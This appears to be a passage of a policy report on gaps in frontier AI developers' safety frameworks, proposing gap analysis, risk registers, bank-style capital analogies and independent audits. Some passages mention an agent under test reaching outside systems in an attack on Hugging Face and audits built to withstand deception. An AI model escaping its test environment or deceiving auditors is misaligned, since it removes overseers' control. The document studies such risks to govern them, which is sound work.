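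**The combined risk from several developers** is the strongest candidate of the three for a neglected risk. No developer has a duty to calculate the total, and the research counts show little work even on the related problem of interactions between AI systems. The combined harm is also at least as large as the harm from the most dangerous single developer. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many parties share a responsibility, it can happen that none of them takes it on.

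A single company can do little about the combined risk from all developers, but regulators that receive reports from several developers could add up the risks with little effort compared with the potential harm. If they don't, they are mainly responsible for the neglect.

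## How companies can find and close the gaps

A developer can find its own coverage gaps more easily than anyone else can, because it can read its unpublished documents and ask its staff what they do. Few developers seem to look systematically. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave all 12 companies scores of 10 per cent or less for their processes to find new kinds of risk. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10 per cent for explaining why they had left particular risks out.

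### Comparing documents line by line

The usual method is a gap analysis, a line-by-line comparison of what a company does with what a standard, law or list of risks calls for. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the European Commission suggests that developers that have not signed the Code of Practice, such as Meta, do a gap analysis.

Outside researchers have made similar comparisons. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the 16 safety and security commitments in the third draft of the Code with the frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures under those commitments, the paper identifies related passages from at least five companies. It does not assess compliance, and a related passage may promise much less than the measure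 requires. The mapping is most useful as a record of what companies have already agreed to do, because it is harder for a company to call a promise impractical when a competitor has already made it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) is a simpler example, a table that places the Code's rules on decisions and responsibilities beside individual companies' frameworks.

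All these comparisons start from the Code, so they can show where a company falls short of it but not which risks the Code omits. A company that checked itself against the Code's four specified risks, for example, would miss emotional dependence.

A developer can take its risk management process from general standards, but it needs a more current source for the risks themselves. Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with standards such as ISO 31000, which organisations in many industries use. The standards are stricter about process and require a systematic search for risks and clear accountability at the top of the organisation. But they were not written for frontier AI, and the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards only every five years.

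### A procedure in five steps

The following procedure combines these practices:

1. Draw up a list of risks without using the company's existing documents.
2. For each risk, record which elements of coverage each document supplies: identification, assessment against a stated level, mitigation and someone responsible.
3. Name the cause of each gap.
4. Add the risk to a framework, give it to another policy with a named owner, refer it to an outside body, or accept it with a written reason.
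5. Set a date and a list of events that reopen the decision.

Someone who did not write the frameworks should draw up the list of risks. That person could start from the MIT taxonomy of 24 risks or the Code's first appendix, and add what the company has learned from incidents, reports of misuse and open-ended testing. Risks that need different safeguards or different owners should have separate entries.

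Employees can also point out gaps, but the law gives them limited help. Under SB 53, a large developer must let certain staff report dangers anonymously and update them monthly on its investigation. Kodama and Chen explain that this channel is for catastrophic risks and breaches of the statute. An employee who notices a serious harm that no document covers may therefore have no right to use it. A company can fix this by accepting such reports anyway. According to its page of RSP versions, Anthropic already lets staff ask informally about possible violations of the RSP. It could invite questions about omissions too.

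For the second step, the assessor should copy the relevant sentence into the record, or leave the cell empty if there isn't one. This prevents people from filling gaps with what they remember or assume. SaferAI's researchers worked this way when they scored the 12 frameworks, giving a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of 780 combinations of company and criterion. One company's task is much smaller. With 24 risks, four elements and two documents, it has 192 cells to fill, which would take 48 hours at 15 minutes each.

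The assessor also has to watch for statements that don't commit the company to anything. In the FGF, for example, OpenAI says it "may solicit" input from outside experts. This wording leaves OpenAI free not to consult anyone, so it should not count as an element of coverage.

Naming the cause of a gap helps a company choose the right remedy. If a framework omits a stage of the model's life, the company can extend it to that stage. If a harm is too small to meet a severity threshold, another policy may suit that harm better, because lowering the threshold might bring in dozens of other risks. If a model falls below a legal compute threshold, the company can voluntarily apply its framework to that model. If the harm comes from several developers together, changing one company's framework will not be enough.

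The choice in the fourth step depends on how much harm would remain and who could reduce it. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that developers specify in advance the possible outcomes of a risk assessment, such as stronger safeguards or a halt to development, and who takes part in the decision. They also note that the standards separate the managers who handle a risk from the body that oversees them. In practice, the person who would have to do the extra work should not decide that the risk is acceptable.

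At OpenAI, several safety and security leaders can propose changes to the FGF, but the legal department oversees the process and helps determine which updates the framework requires. Lawyers are well suited to deciding whether a document satisfies a statute but less likely to notice a danger that no statute mentions. The safety staff should therefore be responsible for the list of risks.

For the last step, METR offers useful triggers in the November 2025 draft of its example framework. A developer would run lighter tests each time effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms) doubles, and before it gives a model new tools or lets more teams use it. The developer could also reopen decisions about uncovered risks at these points. It would still need a fixed date for reviewing them, because the evidence about a risk can change while the model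 stays the same.

### Three cases at OpenAI

The table applies the procedure to OpenAI's published documents. The decisions, owners and reopening events are suggestions, although the job titles come from the FGF.

| | Harmful manipulation | Agent under test reaches outside systems | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PF | No elements | Covers related abilities, such as hacking | No elements |
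| FGF | Risk, safeguard and responsible companies, but no level | All four elements for released models, but internal models only "in some cases" | No elements |
| Other policies | Usage rules and investigations of misuse | Incident response plan | Tests before release, with no published passing score |
| Cause of the gap | No stated level | Stage of the model's life | Risk not listed, and harm below the thresholds |
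| Decision | Add a provisional tier to the FGF | Extend the FGF to all tests of agents with tools | Set a passing score in the policy for releasing models |
| Owner | Head of Preparedness | Chief Information Security Officer | Head of Safety Systems |
| Reopen if | A new model is clearly more persuasive, or investigators find a large campaign | An agent leaves its environment, or testers give agents new tools | A long study finds harm, or a new model scores worse |

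Nobody knows what absolute level of persuasion is dangerous, so OpenAI could begin testing for manipulation by comparing each model with the last. Suppose 500 people talk to the new model and 500 to its predecessor, and the changes in their opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is 20 × √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 1.3 points. Such a test would distinguish a true difference of 3.5 points from chance about four times out of five.

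OpenAI could therefore define a tier for models that are at least four points more persuasive than their predecessors, and require stronger monitoring before it releases one. But five successive models could each gain three points, 15 in total, without reaching the tier, so OpenAI would also need to compare every new model with a fixed older one.

Agents under test need a rule that applies before anything goes wrong. OpenAI says in the FGF that its AI Safety Incident Response Plan covers many types of incident and sets out how to detect, investigate and contain them. But the investigation starts only when someone or something raises an alarm, and in the Hugging Face attack the alarm came too late. Under an extended FGF, the owner would confirm before each test that monitoring was running, that the agents could not make unauthorised outside connections and that a particular person could stop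 the test. The Chief Information Security Officer would be a sensible owner because the people who run the tests have a reason to avoid delays.

Emotional dependence fits better in an ordinary release policy, because OpenAI can usually change how a model responds without withdrawing it. A simple passing rule for the company's existing tests would be that no model may score lower than the one it replaces. The owner would need the authority to hold back a model that fails.

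None of these cases calls for referring the risk elsewhere or accepting it. The clearest candidate for referral is the combined risk from several developers. A company that refers a risk should include its own estimates and name the office that has agreed to receive them, because otherwise it is only dropping the issue.

Cohere's framework excludes nuclear and radiological risks, and risks from autonomous or self-replicating models, because Cohere considers the studies of them immature and often lacking clear theories of how harm would occur. Because Cohere has put this reason in writing, outsiders can examine it and disagree. But the evidence may improve, so a company that accepts a risk on these grounds should record a date for reviewing the evidence.

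### How banks treat risks that their models miss

Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Many estimate their trading risk with a model that calculates value at risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in 100. If regulators approve the model, the bank can use it to work out how much capital it must hold to absorb losses. But a bank may not have good data on every price that affects its portfolio, so the model leaves some risks out.

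The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has rules for these "risks not in VaR". A bank must regularly identify the risks that its model omits or measures badly, estimate their size and hold extra capital for them. If the data are too poor for the usual calculation, the bank estimates the loss from a severe but plausible event. Suppose a bank finds two omitted risks that could cost it £6 million and £9 million. In a simplified version of the calculation, it adds £15 million to its capital requirement. It cannot reduce the total by arguing that the two losses are unlikely to happen together.

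The international Basel rules apply the same idea to the whole bank. Under Pillar 1, banks use set methods to calculate minimum capital for credit, market and operational risk. Under Pillar 2, each bank must also assess other risks that matter to it, such as lending too much to one industry. The supervisor reviews the assessment and can demand more capital.

A bank pays for an omitted risk until it measures the risk properly, whereas an AI developer usually pays nothing for leaving a risk out of its safety framework and may even save the cost of testing. A developer could create a similar incentive for itself by attaching a restriction to every unmeasured risk. For instance, it might deny agents internet access until it has tested their containment, and limit a chatbot to shorter replies on political subjects until it has measured how persuasive the chatbot is. Teams that wanted to remove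 a restriction would then have a reason to measure the risk.

The parallel fails in several ways. Banks can express nearly all these risks in money, so they can add a currency loss to the loss on a bad loan. Deaths, lost privacy and weakened democratic institutions have no common unit. Capital also protects a bank against its own losses, whereas most of the harm from an AI model would fall on other people, and the money a developer had set aside could not reverse a harm such as a pandemic.

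Bank supervisors also have long records of past losses and broad powers to inspect a bank's books, yet they have missed large risks. Pillar 2 was already part of European law when the 2008 financial crisis revealed how badly banks had underestimated the danger from mortgage securities. How well a duty to look for omitted risks works depends on the people who carry it out.

### One combined document or two

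METR's example framework is a single document meant to satisfy both the EU Code and SB 53. In the November draft, METR marks which passages come from the Code or the AI Act, which come from SB 53 and which come from neither. A company that combined its documents could use the same marks to show which promises the law requires and which are voluntary.

A combined document has one list of risks, so staff cannot leave a risk out of one document on the mistaken assumption that the other covers it. They also have only one set of definitions to learn. The PF and the FGF use very different severity thresholds, so an employee who knows only the PF might dismiss a danger that the FGF includes.

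The drawbacks are mostly legal. If the whole text served as the company's framework under SB 53, California could penalise a breach of any promise in it. The process for changing the text would also become more formal. OpenAI, for example, has promised to publish material changes to the FGF and present them to two boards or board committees. Applying such a process to a voluntary policy would slow revisions, though outsiders might welcome that. The SaferAI researchers found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear explanation, and that outsiders struggle to tell a reasonable adjustment from a retreat without a record of changes.

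Keeping a voluntary safety policy separate from the compliance document makes sense for a company whose policy goes well beyond the law or changes often, as Anthropic's RSP does. The company then needs to show which document covers each risk. The RSP refers only to "separate documents", which doesn't tell readers where a particular risk is covered.

A shared register would solve most of the problem. It would list every risk from the first step of the procedure, with the document that covers it, the owner and the date of the next review. Most of it could fit on two pages. Anyone who removed a risk from either document would have to record where it was now covered, so the risk would not drop out unnoticed. When Anthropic removed cyber operations from the RSP, for example, a register would have shown that the FCF still covered them.

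A developer with little to say beyond its legal duties would do better with one document. Two would add work and make it easier to overlook risks.

### The worry that a wider scope dilutes effort

Safety teams have limited time, and a longer list of risks could take attention from the worst ones. Anthropic's experience partly supports this objection. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the policy's rewrite says some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Anthropic had also found in the policy's first year that a three-month deadline for evaluations encouraged rushed testing.

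These problems came from detailed duties attached to particular risks, and listing a risk creates no such duty. After 48 hours of comparing documents, a company might decide that three risks need new safeguards, that eight belong in other policies and that it can accept or refer the rest. It would then spend nearly all its effort on the three. A company without a list also sets priorities, but it doesn't know which risks it has put last.

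The objection applies more strongly to the reviews that follow. If every accepted risk came back to the board each quarter, the directors would soon stop reading. The board could approve the whole register once a year and otherwise see only risks whose circumstances had changed. The company should also be willing to delete the entry for a risk that has stayed negligible through several reviews, provided it records the reason in the register.

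A long register can also look impressive without changing anything. Staff may name a risk owner who has no budget or power. A quick check is to ask each owner what they did about the risk in the past six months and what result would make them delay a release.

### The worry that liability rewards writing less

Because SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, a company may reduce its legal risk by promising less. A written record of accepted risks could also help someone who sues after an accident, because it would prove that the company knew of the danger. A company's lawyers will probably raise both concerns.

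They apply less strongly in Europe, where omitting a risk can itself make a signatory's framework inadequate under the Code. A company that has signed the Code therefore gains little by not recording its reasoning, and a record of sensible reasons may be its best evidence that it took reasonable care.

A company's promises are also more useful when they commit it to specific actions. A developer can promise, for example, to test each major model for persuasiveness, have a particular executive review the result, and publish a summary within 60 days. The company controls whether it does these things, and outsiders can check that it did. No developer can guarantee that its models will never manipulate anyone, and a promise to keep that risk "low" would invite more dispute and give the public less information.

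Developers can put ambitious aims in a separate document. Since February 2026, Anthropic has published a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these are not hard commitments and it will openly grade its progress. By April, it had met two of the goals. It had also replaced one, which was to launch a set of ambitious security research projects, with more detailed goals for those projects. A developer could use such a document to list a risk it does not yet know how to measure and set a deadline for developing a test.

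A roadmap is a weak substitute for a duty because a company can give itself a bad grade and carry on. Still, Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. That is reasonable as long as the company makes clear which statements are only goals. But moving an existing safeguard from the framework to the roadmap weakens a commitment, even if the company honestly labels it a goal.

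Legislators could reduce developers' incentive to write less by specifying more of what frameworks must contain. A developer gains nothing by omitting a risk that the law requires it to include. But legislators would then have to update the law as new risks appear, a problem that company-written frameworks were supposed to avoid.

### External review and independent evaluators

A company that reviews its own risk assessment may miss the same risks twice. Anthropic plans to have at least one outside expert with no stake in the result review its Risk Reports once its models can automate research at the scale its RSP describes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Anthropic must explain in each Risk Report how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess, so a reviewer can question that choice. Williams and Freund point out that the reports otherwise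 rely largely on what the company says about itself.

The EU Code goes further by requiring signatories to get qualified independent evaluators to test each new frontier model, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already assessed. Evaluators should have adequate access, which may include the model's written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. The Code recommends allowing at least 20 business days for testing. The evaluators test for the systemic risks that the signatory has identified, so their results provide little evidence about any it has missed.

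In September 2026, several large developers made a broader but much vaguer promise. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House with four layers of checks. According to the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, companies should have:

- internal controls on their models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
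- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees both sets of reports

The accord lists cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways. The last category fits the attack on Hugging Face fairly well, and the controls are supposed to operate during training. If the signatories keep their word, they will address a risk that some of their own frameworks barely cover. But the accord does not specify what an auditor must test, and nobody can enforce it.

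### Audits required or supported by law

Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. California has so far focused on who would carry out such audits. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ AI evaluators, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of evaluators. An expert told CIO Dive that California's approach is a first step towards a system with more required or expected audits.

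Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend whether California should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems and define what counts as an adequate audit. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes these plans and reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter supporting standards for independent evaluators.

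An evaluator who works inside a company could notice things that an occasional visitor would miss, such as a test that begins and ends between two reports, or employees' worries about a risk that appears in no document. But evaluators who share an office with a development team for a year may start to share its assumptions. Rotating them regularly and giving them the right to report directly to a regulator would help.

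Evaluators' financial ties to developers are a more immediate problem. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a leading supporter of the new laws, points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. An evaluator that embarrasses its client may not get the next contract. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), outside evaluators also described a power imbalance between themselves and the developers.

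Even a completely independent evaluator has limited tools. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a Stanford University researcher, said evaluations become less reliable as they move from a single model to groups of agents. The Hugging Face attack occurred under those conditions.

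In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) place these checks within the broader design of SB 53. They explain that lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 therefore leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies some power to verify the companies' claims.

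Singer and colleagues conclude that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment, and they consider the level of detail in frameworks one of the state's important early choices. Independent experts are hard to find. For example, people who wrote or advised on the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the Californian office that receives incident reports.

If a company says nothing about a risk, public bodies have no claim to verify. Beyond the risks that SB 53 lists, the state trusts each developer to decide what its framework should discuss.

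### Why an audit can miss what a framework omits

If a company's framework covers only biological weapons, and the company runs every test and maintains every safeguard it promised, an auditor who checks whether it followed the framework will find nothing wrong. The company could pass this audit every year while criminals used its models to defraud millions of people.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a definition of auditing that could avoid this. Auditors would use non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The evaluation is needed to find omitted risks, because verifying claims cannot reveal them. It works only if the standard includes the missing risk or requires the developer to search for risks beyond its own list. The paper also proposes four levels of assurance, from an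 audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. A higher level would make the findings more trustworthy but would not necessarily widen the range of risks the auditor considers.

Financial auditors can check a company's list of debts to confirm that each one is real, but they can't use it to find debts the company left out. To find those, they also look at payments the company made after the end of the year and check which debts the payments settled. If one of these debts existed before the year ended and is missing from the accounts, the company omitted it.

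An AI auditor could work backwards in the same way, starting from incidents, complaints and reports of misuse and asking which document should have covered each one. An auditor who started from the Hugging Face attack would soon have reached the words "in some cases" in the FGF. The auditor could also sample risks from an independent list and ask the company to show where it covers each one or explain why it decided not to.

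Either check needs to be in the auditor's instructions, which also need to grant access to unpublished frameworks, incident records and the register of risks. California could include this in its standards for verification organisations. Developers can also ask for it now, since they sign the contract that sets out what the auditor will examine.
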